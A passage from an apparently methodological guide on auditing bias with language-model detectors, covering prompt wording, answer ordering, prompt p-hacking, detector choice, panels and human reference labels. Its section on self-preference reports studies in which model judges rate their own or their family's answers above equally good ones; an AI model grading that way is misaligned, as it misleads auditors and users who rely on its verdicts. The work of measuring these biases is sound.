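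The effect also changes direction, so an auditor can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people. o3-mini agreed a little more when the prompt attributed a statement to "a person" than when it gave no source, while the other three models agreed a little less.

Leaving the source out is simpler. Other details belong on the list of things to leave out as well. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, describe 12 ways to bias a model that compares answers, which include telling it that 90% of people prefer one answer, mentioning the writer's identity, naming a famous model as the author, and adding an invented citation. Some of these cues can be in the audited text itself. An auditor can remove bylines, web addresses and phrases in which a chatbot names its maker, though a detector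 may still recognise a familiar source from its style. (Masking names is also a way to test a finished detector.)

Sometimes the prompt has to include the source, for example to make clear which government "our government" refers to. A press release on Germani and Spitale's study, distributed by the German science news service idw, recommends asking the question both with and without the source and treating any change in the answer as a warning. In an audit, it makes sense to publish both figures.

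### Questions, answer options and scales

A question can suggest its own answer. *FramingQA* (2026) tested this with factual questions that mentioned either the correct answer or a wrong one. The models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact, even with the same evidence. "How is this article biased?" also suggests its answer, and "Is this article biased?" is only slightly better, since it mentions only one of the two answers. Prompt B asks about something more specific and lists every permitted answer.

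Leading questions may have less effect on newer models, at least when the right answer is fairly clear. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, asked models whether 100 scientific peer reviews were written by people or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct share of AI reviews was zero. GPT-5.1 labelled 2% as AI with a plain prompt and 8% with a leading one. Only one other model reached 3% with the leading prompt, and the five newest stayed at zero. Bias is usually less clear-cut than the authorship of these reviews, so leading questions probably have more effect in an audit.

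The number of texts in a prompt also affected the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled none of the reviews AI-written when it received them one at a time, whichever prompt it had. When it received them in batches of ten, it labeled 11% to 13% of them AI-written. Batches save money, but an auditor who uses them should first check that they give the same labels as single texts.

When a detector compares two answers, their order can decide the result. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each chose the better summary in 1,200 pairs, then chose again with the order reversed. GPT-OSS-120B picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%.

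A detector's preference for the first answer turns into political bias if one side always comes first. Suppose the paired answers are equally good, the left-leaning one is always first, and the detector automatically picks the first answer in 24% of pairs and splits the rest evenly. The left-leaning answer will win 62% of the time. Running both orders and averaging the results cancels the advantage. The auditor should still report how often the two orders disagreed, because a detector that reverses half of its verdicts is mostly guessing, even if its average is balanced. An "equal" option helps with real ties, but it adds another inconsistency when the detector calls two answers equal in one order and picks one of them in the other.

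The order of items in the prompt matters even when the detector scores a single text. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), models favour certain positions in the list of possible scores, and the order of the criteria in a rubric also affects their judgments. The remedy is to put every option in every position equally often and average the results, which takes only five rotations of the list for a five-point scale.

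Longer scales have a different problem. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), which examined models that score clinical tests, cites several studies in which models avoided the ends of a scale and favored the middle. This can shrink a real difference between two audited systems. For example, on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (extreme), suppose one newspaper's articles all deserve a 1, while half of another's deserve a 1 and half deserve a 3. If the detector gives a 2 whenever it should give a 3, the second newspaper's average falls from 2 to 1.5 while the first's stays at 1, which halves the gap between them.

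Simple labels avoid this, but they aren't always more reliable. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that models gave identical answers across wordings in 32% of cases on yes-or-no tasks and 14% on rating tasks, but after subtracting chance agreement, the yes-or-no tasks were slightly less consistent (0.21 against 0.28). The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scale. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024), asking older models for a named label gave better results than asking for a numerical score in nine of twelve comparisons. Labels seem a reasonable default unless the audit needs to measure degrees of bias, in which case the rubric should define each number, including the one for no bias.

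### Examples and explanations

Worked examples show the detector where the line is between biased and unbiased, which a definition often can't do, but they can also push it toward one answer. In a second task, Thomas and colleagues gave models 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and asked which day had fewer calories. The second day was correct about half the time. When the prompt included examples, 12 of the 17 models with usable results chose the second day more often than with a plain prompt. Grok 4.20 rose from 48% to 58% and Gemini 3 Flash from 47% to 58%, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 48% to 44%. With only 100 pairs, some of these shifts are probably chance.

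If all the biased examples in the prompt come from one political side, the detector could learn to associate the label with that side's vocabulary. It is safer to write the examples in mirrored pairs, with the same loaded phrase or missing counter-argument in a left-wing text and a right-wing text, and to include an unbiased text from each side. The examples should not come from the audited texts, because the prompt would then contain the answers to part of the audit.

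Where the explanation goes matters because a language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on those before it. An explanation written after the label can only justify it, but one written first can change the label, for better or worse. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, asking for an explanation improved results in seven of twelve comparisons and harmed them in four. Many newer models reason privately before they write anything, so the order of the visible answer probably matters less for them.

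What the prompt asks the detector to explain is likely to matter more. "Explain how it is biased" requires the detector to argue that the text is biased. An auditor could instead ask it to quote any phrases in which the writer takes a side, or to write "none", before giving the label. This also makes the label easier for a person to check. The press release on Germani and Spitale's work suggests separate scores for evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments, with a short reason for each, to keep the model focused on the content. However, these criteria measure how good an argument is, and a well-argued text can be very one-sided.

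### How often a choice of settings changes the conclusion

All these effects concern individual labels, and some will cancel out over thousands of texts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the effects don't cancel out. They collected 37 annotation tasks from published social science, such as identifying the ideology of a tweet, and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Most bias audits test hypotheses of this kind.

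Baumann and colleagues tested each hypothesis with human labels first, and then again with the labels from every combination of model and prompt. There were three possible conclusions: no statistically significant difference, a difference in one direction, or a difference in the other. If a model's labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels, they counted it as wrong. They summarised the results with two measures:

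- *Risk* is the probability of a wrong conclusion when a researcher picks one reasonable combination of settings at random.
- *Feasibility* is whether at least one of the combinations leads to a particular wrong conclusion.

Risk describes what happens to an honest researcher who has to choose something, and feasibility describes what is available to someone who goes looking. The formula for risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

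risk = (false positive rate + miss rate + reversal rate) / 2

The false positive rate is the share of hypotheses with no difference in the human labels for which the model's labels show one. The other two rates are the shares of hypotheses with a difference in the human labels for which the model's labels miss it or reverse it. GPT-4o had a false positive rate of 26.3%, missed 31.7% of the differences and reversed 4.3%, so its risk was 31%, the lowest of the 18 models. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%.

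The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks that involved ideology or the framing of an issue, which are the closest to a political bias audit. On one task, some settings led to the wrong conclusion half the time despite scoring 0.93 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure.

Today's detectors are much stronger than GPT-4o, and risk fell as models improved, so 31% probably overstates their risk. Nakamura and colleagues found that models from 2026 agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. But that study compared labels, and Baumann and colleagues mainly argue that good labels can still lead to a wrong conclusion. We can't assume the risk has disappeared until someone repeats the test with current models.

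The feasibility results were far worse. For 94.4% of the null hypotheses, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive. For 98.1% of the real differences, at least one combination hid the difference, and for 68.3%, at least one reversed it. Even with only the seven best models, 69.7% of the null hypotheses could still yield a false positive.

Baumann and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict this. In their analysis of what predicts a wrong conclusion, the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance, which could suggest that wording hardly matters.

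The analysis recorded only whether each prompt contained examples and whether it was detailed or brief, so two detailed prompts with different wording counted as the same. The whole analysis explained just 15.4% of the variation in wrong conclusions, and the effects of individual wordings could easily account for some of the rest.

Two prompt wordings can perform equally well when averaged over thousands of hypotheses, even if they err on different ones. One might create a false gap between two newspapers and hide a real gap between two parties, while the other does the reverse. A researcher who cares about the two newspapers can then choose the wording that creates the false gap, and its average performance on other hypotheses is irrelevant.

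A few attempts are often enough to get a false positive. The seven best models had an average false positive rate of about 27%, so if attempts were independent, four would produce at least one false positive 72% of the time (1 − 0.73⁴). Baumann and colleagues found about the same rate, 69.7%, with at least 35 combinations per task, so different settings evidently tend to make the same mistakes. That gives some protection, but not much against a person who keeps trying.

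An auditor can bias the result without being dishonest. Suppose an auditor expects tabloids to be more biased than broadsheets, and the first prompt finds no difference. The auditor reads some of the labels, finds mistakes, as there always are some, and improves the prompt. If the second version shows the expected gap, the auditor has no reason to look for more mistakes and stops. Each step was reasonable, but the auditor looked for mistakes only when the result was unexpected. The published audit will include only the second prompt, so readers will have no way of knowing about the first.

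### Fixing several wordings in advance

An auditor can prevent this by finishing the prompts before seeing any of the audit's results. They can develop the prompts on texts outside the audit, ideally without knowing which group each text belongs to. Nakamura and colleagues suggest labelling a small random sample by hand, then running several models and reading the texts on which they disagree, because those are the most likely to expose a gap in the rules. The auditor can revise the rules as often as necessary at this stage, since there is no difference between groups to aim for.

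Once the rules are settled, the auditor writes several versions of the prompt, perhaps five, that differ in sentence structure and not just vocabulary. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring a prompt's clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, which could have been chance. Five versions that differ only in synonyms would probably agree and give the auditor false confidence. The auditor can also ask a colleague whether all five would lead a person to apply the same labels.

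The auditor then registers the plan publicly with a date. Besides the prompts, it should specify the following:

- the exact model and its settings
- how many texts go into each prompt, and in what order the options appear
- what happens to answers that don't fit the permitted labels
- which comparison will be the main result.

The temperature setting controls how random a model's output is. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, raising it from almost zero to 0.7 reduced agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt from 0.89 to 0.39, about as large a drop as rewording the prompt caused.

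Registration is weaker here than in a medical trial. A trial's data don't exist when the researchers register their plan, but a released model is always available, so an auditor could secretly run 50 prompts on the audited texts and then register the best one. Thomas and colleagues propose registering the prompts and running them on the next suitable model to be released. In their tests, most settings that had produced a false effect on one model didn't do so on the next (17 of 23 cases with the peer reviews and 32 of 44 with the food diaries). The food diary figure may overstate how well the method works. They counted any result of 53% or more as a false effect, but chance can easily move a result based on 100 pairs by five points, so some of these effects would probably have vanished anyway. The wait for a new model averaged about two weeks in the period they studied. The larger burden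 in a bias audit is having to check an unfamiliar detector against human labels before trusting it.

Finally, the auditor runs every registered prompt and reports every result. Without registration, the auditor could publish only the result with the largest gap. Suppose five prompts put the gap between two newspapers at 6, 5, 1, 7 and −2 points. The report should give all five figures, not just the average of 3.4, so that readers can see that the direction of the gap depends on the wording.

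If an audit needs a single label for each text, it can use the majority vote of several prompts. Liu found that a majority vote of ten prompts reduced the variation due to wording by 90% and raised accuracy by about 9%. Ten prompts cost ten times as much to run as one, but Subasic and colleagues used a cheaper method that got 86% of the benefit of five prompts for about twice the cost of one.

A vote can't remove an error that all the prompts share. If each of them names the party, or uses a definition that fits one side's writing style better than the other's, they will produce the same wrong answer. The five gaps would then be similar, but each would be too large. Only a comparison with human labels can reveal this error, and the statistical corrections that Baumann and colleagues tested also require such labels.

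## Choosing the detector model

Running five registered prompts on one model does not reduce the errors that come from the model itself. When Abboud and colleagues changed detectors but kept the prompt and answers fixed, every score rose. Detectors differ in how readily they label a text biased, which political slant they detect, how well they process dialects, and how they rate text from their own developer's models.

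### One prompt, four detectors

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok. xAI presents it as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from 145 countries. Four models gave every article one of five labels, from strongly biased against the politician (−2) to strongly biased in their favour (+2). All four used the same prompt, which defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does. The average bias in the table ignores direction, so −1 and +1 count the same.

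| Detector | Neutral, Wikipedia | Neutral, Grokipedia | Average bias, Wikipedia | Average bias, Grokipedia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.7% | 15.2% | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.239 |
| Grok 4 | 70.0% | 65.6% | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.041 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 86.7% | 79.2% | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.7% | 84.1% | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.076 |

All four models, even Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased. But the gap is almost six times as large with Claude as with Grok, so an auditor who used only one of them could have reported a substantial difference or hardly any, depending on which one.

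Much of the disagreement between models comes from how strictly they judge neutrality. Claude called 25% of all the articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%, so the two must have given different labels to at least about 62% of them. In this audit, the choice of model mattered far more than the definition of neutrality in the prompt. When Vlahos and colleagues deleted that definition and reran 100 pairs of articles, only about 14% of the labels changed.

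A strict detector tends to produce larger gaps in points because it finds more bias everywhere. Grokipedia's bias score is 34% higher than Wikipedia's with Claude as the detector, 48% higher with Mistral, 60% higher with DeepSeek and 11% higher with Grok. DeepSeek has the second-smallest gap in points but the largest in percent. Vlahos and colleagues warn that using only Grok and DeepSeek would probably underestimate the difference between the encyclopedias. This is true of Grok on either measure, but of DeepSeek only when the gap is measured in points. Vlahos and colleagues didn't compare the detectors' ratings with human annotators' ratings, so we don't know which detector came closest.

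### Political leaning

The same audit found that Grokipedia was more favourable to economically right-wing politicians than to others, while Wikipedia was slightly more favourable to politicians whose parties support LGBT equality. Political bias in the detector could affect findings like these. If it classifies praise for a left-wing minister as fact and the same praise for a right-wing minister as slant, it will find favouritism toward the right in an even-handed encyclopedia. Vlahos and colleagues chose four models with different reputations partly for this reason, though they note that most leading models score left of centre on political tests.

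*Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, for this kind of error, using news articles that people had labelled left, centre or right. One of its two collections has an article of each kind for each of 1,022 events. GPT-3.5 labelled 60.5% of the left-leaning articles as centre, about 6 percentage points more than the share of right-leaning articles it labelled as centre. An audit with this detector would make left-leaning outlets look more neutral than they are.

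The cause is less clear. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model leans left, but they also observe that left-leaning articles tend to show their slant later in the text, which might make it harder to detect. They assume that the human labels are unbiased. The effect on an audit is much the same whatever the cause, but switching models would help only if the model is the cause.

The lean varied by topic, so subtracting 6 points would not correct it. On President Obama's policies, GPT-3.5 labelled left-leaning articles as centre 31 points more often than right-leaning ones. On coverage of the Trump administration, the difference was 58 points in the opposite direction. These topics had only 99 and 70 articles, and Lin and colleagues chose them because they were extremes, so chance probably exaggerates the differences. Still, one detector could make quite different errors on two newspapers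 that cover different subjects. Changing the model can also reverse the lean. Mistral 7B, a small model, leaned right overall.

A detector can also appear balanced because it does little to distinguish slanted articles from centrist ones. Adding a sentence that told GPT-3.5 to be unbiased cut the overall lean from 6 points to 1, but it also cut the share of slanted articles that the model flagged from 15.4% to 6.7%. A version that Lin and colleagues trained further on left-leaning articles had no lean on this measure, but only because it had stopped calling articles centre, and it labelled every centrist article as left. When comparing candidates, the auditor needs to check sensitivity and specificity as well as lean.

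### Topics mistaken for positions

Some detectors infer an article's politics from its subject. Wang, Haider and colleagues asked GPT-4o, the detector used in their news dashboard, to explain its labels. They found that it associated climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, regardless of the article's stance.

Suppose two newspapers publish only neutral articles. In one, 20% of articles are about crime and 5% are about climate, and in the other these shares are reversed. If the detector labels half of the crime articles Republican and half of the climate articles Democratic, the first paper's share of articles labeled Republican will be 7.5 points higher than its share labeled Democratic, and the second paper will have the opposite gap. The audit will show a 15-point difference in slant between two papers that differ only in what they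 cover.

The choice of subjects is itself a form of bias, but the dashboard measures it separately by counting articles on each topic. If the political label also reflects the topic, the dashboard counts the same editorial choice twice. The taxonomy may be partly responsible, since it defines political lean as alignment with the "viewpoints, policies, or concerns" of a party. An article about crime arguably addresses a Republican concern, so GPT-4o may have been following its instructions. Removing "concerns" from the definition would be worth trying before replacing the model.

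Wang, Haider and colleagues consider relative comparisons safer than individual labels, particularly between articles about the same event. Such articles share a subject, so any bias the subject causes in the detector affects both. This doesn't hold for newspapers' overall scores, because each newspaper covers a different mix of subjects. The auditor can instead compare newspapers topic by topic, or give each topic the same weight in every newspaper's average.

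### Dialect

Before large language models, researchers usually detected online abuse with classifiers, smaller models trained on posts that people had labelled as offensive or harmless. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined several widely used collections of such posts and found that those with features of African American English, a dialect spoken mainly by Black Americans, tended to have higher toxicity ratings. They attribute this to annotators who were insensitive to differences in dialect and mistook harmless expressions for offensive ones.

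Classifiers trained on these labels learned the same mistake. Tweets in the dialect, and tweets by people who identified themselves as African American, were up to twice as likely as others to be labeled "offensive". Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found systematic racial bias in all of them. Anyone who used such a classifier to compare the abusiveness of different communities would have overstated it for Black users. Testing the classifier against more labels of the same kind would not have revealed the bias, because those labels were biased too.

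Today's detectors learn from far more varied text, so the figures from 2019 don't apply to them. They can still misread slang, irony and reclaimed insults, which are all common in bias audits of social media. Sap and colleagues proposed telling annotators a tweet's dialect, or its author's likely race, before they label it. Giving a language model this information risks the same distortion as naming a political party. A rule that applies to every text is safer, such as telling the detector to judge a phrase by its meaning in the writer's own dialect.

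A model's general reputation is a poor guide to how it will handle such texts, and a result from a single prompt or collection of texts can easily mislead an auditor too. *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection* (Das, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had four models label 3,003 tweets that contained words from a list of hateful terms. Each prompt gave the model an identity. Llama 3.1 matched the human majority on 80% of the tweets when told that it was an annotator with no disability, the best result of the four. It matched on only 55% when told that it was Muslim, the worst result. It also matched on 55% when told that it was *not* Muslim, so the mention of religion seems to have mattered more than the viewpoint. GPT-3.5 stayed between 73% and 76% with all eleven identities. On a second collection of texts, Llama was right about 85% of the time with either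 religious identity.

### Judging its own family's writing

When the audited system is a chatbot, the detector may be the same model or a closely related one. *Self-preference* is a detector's tendency to rate its own text higher than equally good text from others. It is hard to measure, since a good model may rate its own answers higher because they are better.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate the two. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same question counted as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one from another model twice, with the order of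 the answers swapped the second time. A choice counted only if the model picked its own answer both times.

Even a model without self-preference will sometimes pick its own answer twice. For a baseline, Yang and colleagues gave each model pairs of other models' answers, designated one answer in each pair, and recorded how often the model chose it in both orders. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates:

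- LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan: 0.741 − 0.434 = +0.307
- Grok 4 Fast: 0.373 − 0.337 = +0.035 (the unrounded rates differ by slightly less than 0.036)
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229

Eight models clearly favoured their own answers and nine clearly disfavoured them. The other three, including Grok 4 Fast, showed no reliable preference. Better models were not consistently fairer. A score near zero is not enough to recommend a detector. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001, but it picked the better answer only 51% of the time when the difference in quality was obvious, which is close to guessing.

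The baseline corrects for models whose verdicts change when the order changes, but it probably doesn't remove a preference for a certain style. A model that prefers long, structured answers and also writes them would seem to favour itself. For an audit, it hardly matters whether the model favours its style or itself, since its own answers benefit either way. A larger limitation is that "equally good" was defined by scores from GPT-5 and Gemini, which had a rank correlation of only 0.66. The questions were also mostly unpolitical, so the figures can't be used to correct a political audit.

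Yang and colleagues didn't separate a model's preference for its own text from a preference for text from its model family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) offers some evidence of family preference in models that handle images as well as text. In nine of 12 pairings, a model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured another Qwen-based model. All the judges in that study also favoured themselves to some extent, which doesn't fit well with Yang and colleagues' nine negative results. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so an auditor can't assume even the direction of the effect for a new detector.

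Bias detection itself provides two further examples. Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 continue the beginnings of political articles and then label the results. It labelled about 70% of its own continuations centrist, whereas methods based on vocabulary and similarity to known articles put only about 15% in the centre. The Grokipedia audit is less clear. Vlahos and colleagues take Grok's verdict against Grokipedia as a sign that the bias is really in the articles, and it is hard to see why self-preference would produce that verdict. But Grok also found the smallest gap, in both points and percent, which could equally mean that it mildly prefers its own writing or that it is less sensitive to differences between articles.

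An audit can limit the effect of a detector's bias by having it compare two answers from the same model. Anthropic's test of even-handedness does this, so a general preference for Claude's style would help both answers equally. Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives rates each answer separately, so it lacks this protection. OpenAI's audit is more exposed, because GPT-5 graded single answers and found GPT-5 models about 30% less biased than older ones. The improvement may be entirely real, but a detector from another company would have made it more convincing.

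The simplest precaution is to choose a detector unrelated to any audited system. If that isn't possible, the auditor can use one detector from each audited system's model family and compare the gaps. For example, company A's detector might score A's chatbot 5 points better than B's, while B's detector scores B's chatbot 3 points better. A stricter detector can widen a gap but doesn't normally reverse it, so the disagreement probably has another cause, quite possibly self-preference. Averaging the two results puts A ahead by 1 point, but that is right only if both detectors are equally strict and inflate their own company's score by the same amount.

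### Anthropic's check of its own grader

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade Claude models and their competitors, so it had good reason to test other graders. On whether a pair of answers was even-handed, Sonnet agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed on only 85%. Anthropic also took the overall scores of the six audited models from each grader and correlated them:

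| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Opposing perspectives | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that its results were "not strongly dependent on which model was used as the grader" is weaker than it looks, though Anthropic deserves credit for running and publishing the check.

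Most pairs pass the test, so graders can often agree by chance. The six models' even-handedness scores average 89.5%, and two graders that each passed that share of pairs at random would agree on 81%. Agreement of 92% is clearly better than that, but much less impressive than it would be if half of the pairs failed. The figure for human graders is also hard to compare without knowing how many pairs they passed.

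An overall agreement rate also doesn't show where the disagreements are. If they all concerned one of the six models, an 8% disagreement overall would mean disagreement on 48% of that model's pairs. The Anthropic appendix, which covers a sample of 250 prompts, reports the largest gap in even-handedness for Llama 4. GPT-5 was more lenient toward vague answers and accepted some pairs in which one side's case had noticeably better evidence and structure. Using GPT-5 as the grader therefore helps chatbots that often write such answers and hardly affects those that rarely do. This is differential error in at least one of the graders, unless it counts as a disagreement about the definition.

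The correlations are based on only six models, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.98, and the interval around 0.76 includes zero. Llama 4 also strongly influences the even-handedness result, because it scored 66% while the others scored between 89% and 97%. If another grader kept Llama at 66% but reversed the order of the other five, so that GPT-5 came first with 97% and Gemini fifth with 89%, the correlation with Sonnet's scores would still be 0.90. That is higher than the correlation Anthropic found.

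Correlation also ignores constant differences. If GPT-5 had scored every model 20 points lower than Sonnet did, the correlation would be 1, but readers would have got a very different impression of how even-handed chatbots are. Anthropic's check suggests that the two graders mostly flag the same pairs as lopsided. It can't show that the order of the top four models would stay the same with a different grader, since they are within 3 points of each other, and Anthropic treats them as similar. It also couldn't reveal a mistake that Claude and GPT-5 both make, such as overrating how persuasive one side's arguments are.

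### Panels of detectors

The obvious response is to use several detectors, since the result from a single detector can depend on which model is chosen. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had chatbots answer questions about mental health. They then used identical prompts to ask three small models whether each answer advised managing the problem at home, visiting a doctor, or seeking tests or a specialist. The models agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.118. Llama labeled nearly every answer as advising both home care and a doctor's visit, while OLMo and Qwen were much stricter.

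The disagreements changed the conclusions. By OLMo's labels, one chatbot advised patients who wrote with little detail to see a doctor more often than patients who wrote with care. Qwen's labels for the same answers showed the opposite, and both differences were statistically significant. A researcher who used only one of these detectors would have published a confident result with no sign that the other detector contradicted it. These models are tiny by current standards, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and larger models usually agree better. But even the four much stronger models in the Grokipedia audit all gave the same label to only 24% of articles, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.403.

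A panel of detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. If three detectors are each right about 85% of texts and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 94% of the time. Averaging can also cancel opposite leanings. But if all three fail on the same texts, the vote is right only about 85% of the time, and if all three lean left, so does their average. Their agreement then makes the result look more reliable than it is. Choosing models from different developers makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

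The rule for combining the labels can matter as much as the choice of detectors. In the Grokipedia audit, the average gap across the four detectors is 0.112, and Claude accounts for 53% of it because it is so strict. In a majority vote on whether each article is neutral, Claude would have little influence, because the three more lenient detectors would usually outvote it. Among the three models of Liu and colleagues, Llama almost always answers yes on doctor's visits, so a majority vote would be yes whenever either of the other two also answered yes.

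The auditor should therefore choose the rule for combining detectors in advance and publish each detector's result next to the combined one. Liu and colleagues also recommend reporting how well the detectors agree, as researchers do for human annotators. If the detectors disagree about the direction of a gap, no combining rule will show which is right.

### Review by a second model

A cheaper arrangement is to have a second model check the first one's reasoning before giving the final label. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading hint, such as a claim that most people or leading experts had chosen a certain option, or that the user believed it was correct. Qwen2.5-72B answered first. A reviewing model then received the question and Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave its own answer without any warning about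 the hint.

Qwen alone was right 80.5% of the time. Accuracy rose only to 82.4% when GPT-4o reviewed every question, but reached 88.4% when the researchers chose the reviewer by type of hint. They kept GPT-4o for three of the four types, so the additional gain came entirely from replacing it on questions that included the user's opinion. On those questions, switching to GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, raised accuracy from 63% to 87%. In a real audit, nobody labels texts in advance by the kind of mistake they will cause, so this improvement would be hard to reproduce.

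Being a good detector did not make a model a good reviewer. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 resisted most of the hints better than any other model when it answered alone. It was right 87.5% of the time on questions with hints about majority opinion, but when it reviewed Qwen's answers to such questions, the final accuracy was 40%. Qwen alone was right 83% of the time, so the review must have turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

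Wang, Lou and colleagues also argue that the reviewer should come from a different family than the model it reviews. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of family, because the reviewed model's ability changed too. In the same-family test, the large Qwen model reviewed a much smaller one, while in the other tests the reviewers checked the large Qwen model.

They chose their reviewers by testing each candidate on questions with known answers. When they left those results out and relied only on how different each candidate was from Qwen and how well it resisted the hints, their rule picked Kimi every time, and accuracy fell to 66%. In a bias audit, the equivalent of those known answers is a sample of texts that people have labelled.

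## Collecting human labels to check against

People who label texts for bias often disagree. According to figures collected in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), experts who labelled single sentences from news articles reached only about 0.4 on Krippendorff's alpha. In another study, crowd workers, recruited online and paid by the task, agreed no better than chance. By contrast, four highly qualified annotators in a pilot described by Fang and colleagues scored above 0.85 when they rated how specific students' study goals were.

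Bias is a vaguer concept than goal specificity, so some of this gap will remain whatever the auditor does. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting near-perfect agreement from a model when people agree only moderately. They also recommend deciding in advance how much agreement the analysis needs, so that the auditor doesn't settle for whatever the detector achieves. But the quality of human labels depends largely on how the auditor collects them.

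### Which texts to label

A random sample is the simplest choice because figures from it apply directly to the whole collection, but it is inefficient when bias is rare. If 10% of texts are biased, a random sample of 500 contains about 50 biased ones, and a sensitivity of 80% measured on those 50 has a margin of error of about 11 points. An auditor who wants to compare two newspapers needs that many biased texts from each, so it makes sense to sample each newspaper separately.

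The auditor can find more biased texts by sampling heavily from those the detector flagged, but then has to record each text's probability of selection. Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 articles. Annotators label 150 flagged articles and find bias in 120. They label 150 unflagged articles and find bias in 6.

A flagged article had a 30% chance of selection and an unflagged one only 1.6%, so each flagged article in the sample represents about 3 articles and each unflagged one about 63. With these weights, 7.8% of articles are biased and the detector catches 51% of them. If the auditor pooled the 300 labels without weighting them, these figures would be 42% and 95%.

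The weighted sensitivity estimate depends heavily on the six biased articles that the detector missed. If the annotators had found only three, the estimate would be 68%. This makes it worth spending more of the budget on unflagged texts.

Borderline texts, such as those on which several detectors disagree, are also worth oversampling, and they need weights too. Leaving out texts that seem too ambiguous makes the detector look better than it is, and weighting can't correct for texts that had no chance of selection. Finally, the auditor can't reuse the texts they used to develop the prompt, because they have already adjusted its rules to fit those texts.

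### Who labels them

The annotators behind older hate speech datasets often mistook harmless African American English for abuse. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) followed up in *Annotators with Attitudes* by examining how annotators' beliefs affect such judgments. They had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 online posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained harmless swearing. The participants also answered questionnaires about their politics and attitudes.

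Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, gave the anti-Black posts lower racism ratings. The correlation was −0.57, so these beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings between annotators. More conservative annotators also gave lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.44. Race mattered less. Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. Balancing a panel by race alone would therefore leave much of the difference in attitudes uncontrolled.

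In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, though the effects were modest. This suggests that conservative annotators are not simply more lenient. A mostly conservative panel could therefore understate racism against Black people and overstate the offensiveness of harmless posts written by them. The reference labels would then contain differential error, and a detector with the same leanings would look accurate when checked against them.

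Sap and colleagues found a hint of this in Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of the other annotators. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they call the analysis a pilot. They asked annotators for personal impressions and deliberately gave them no definition of racism. A detailed definition would probably reduce the differences between annotators, though some of the older datasets had one and still showed racial bias.

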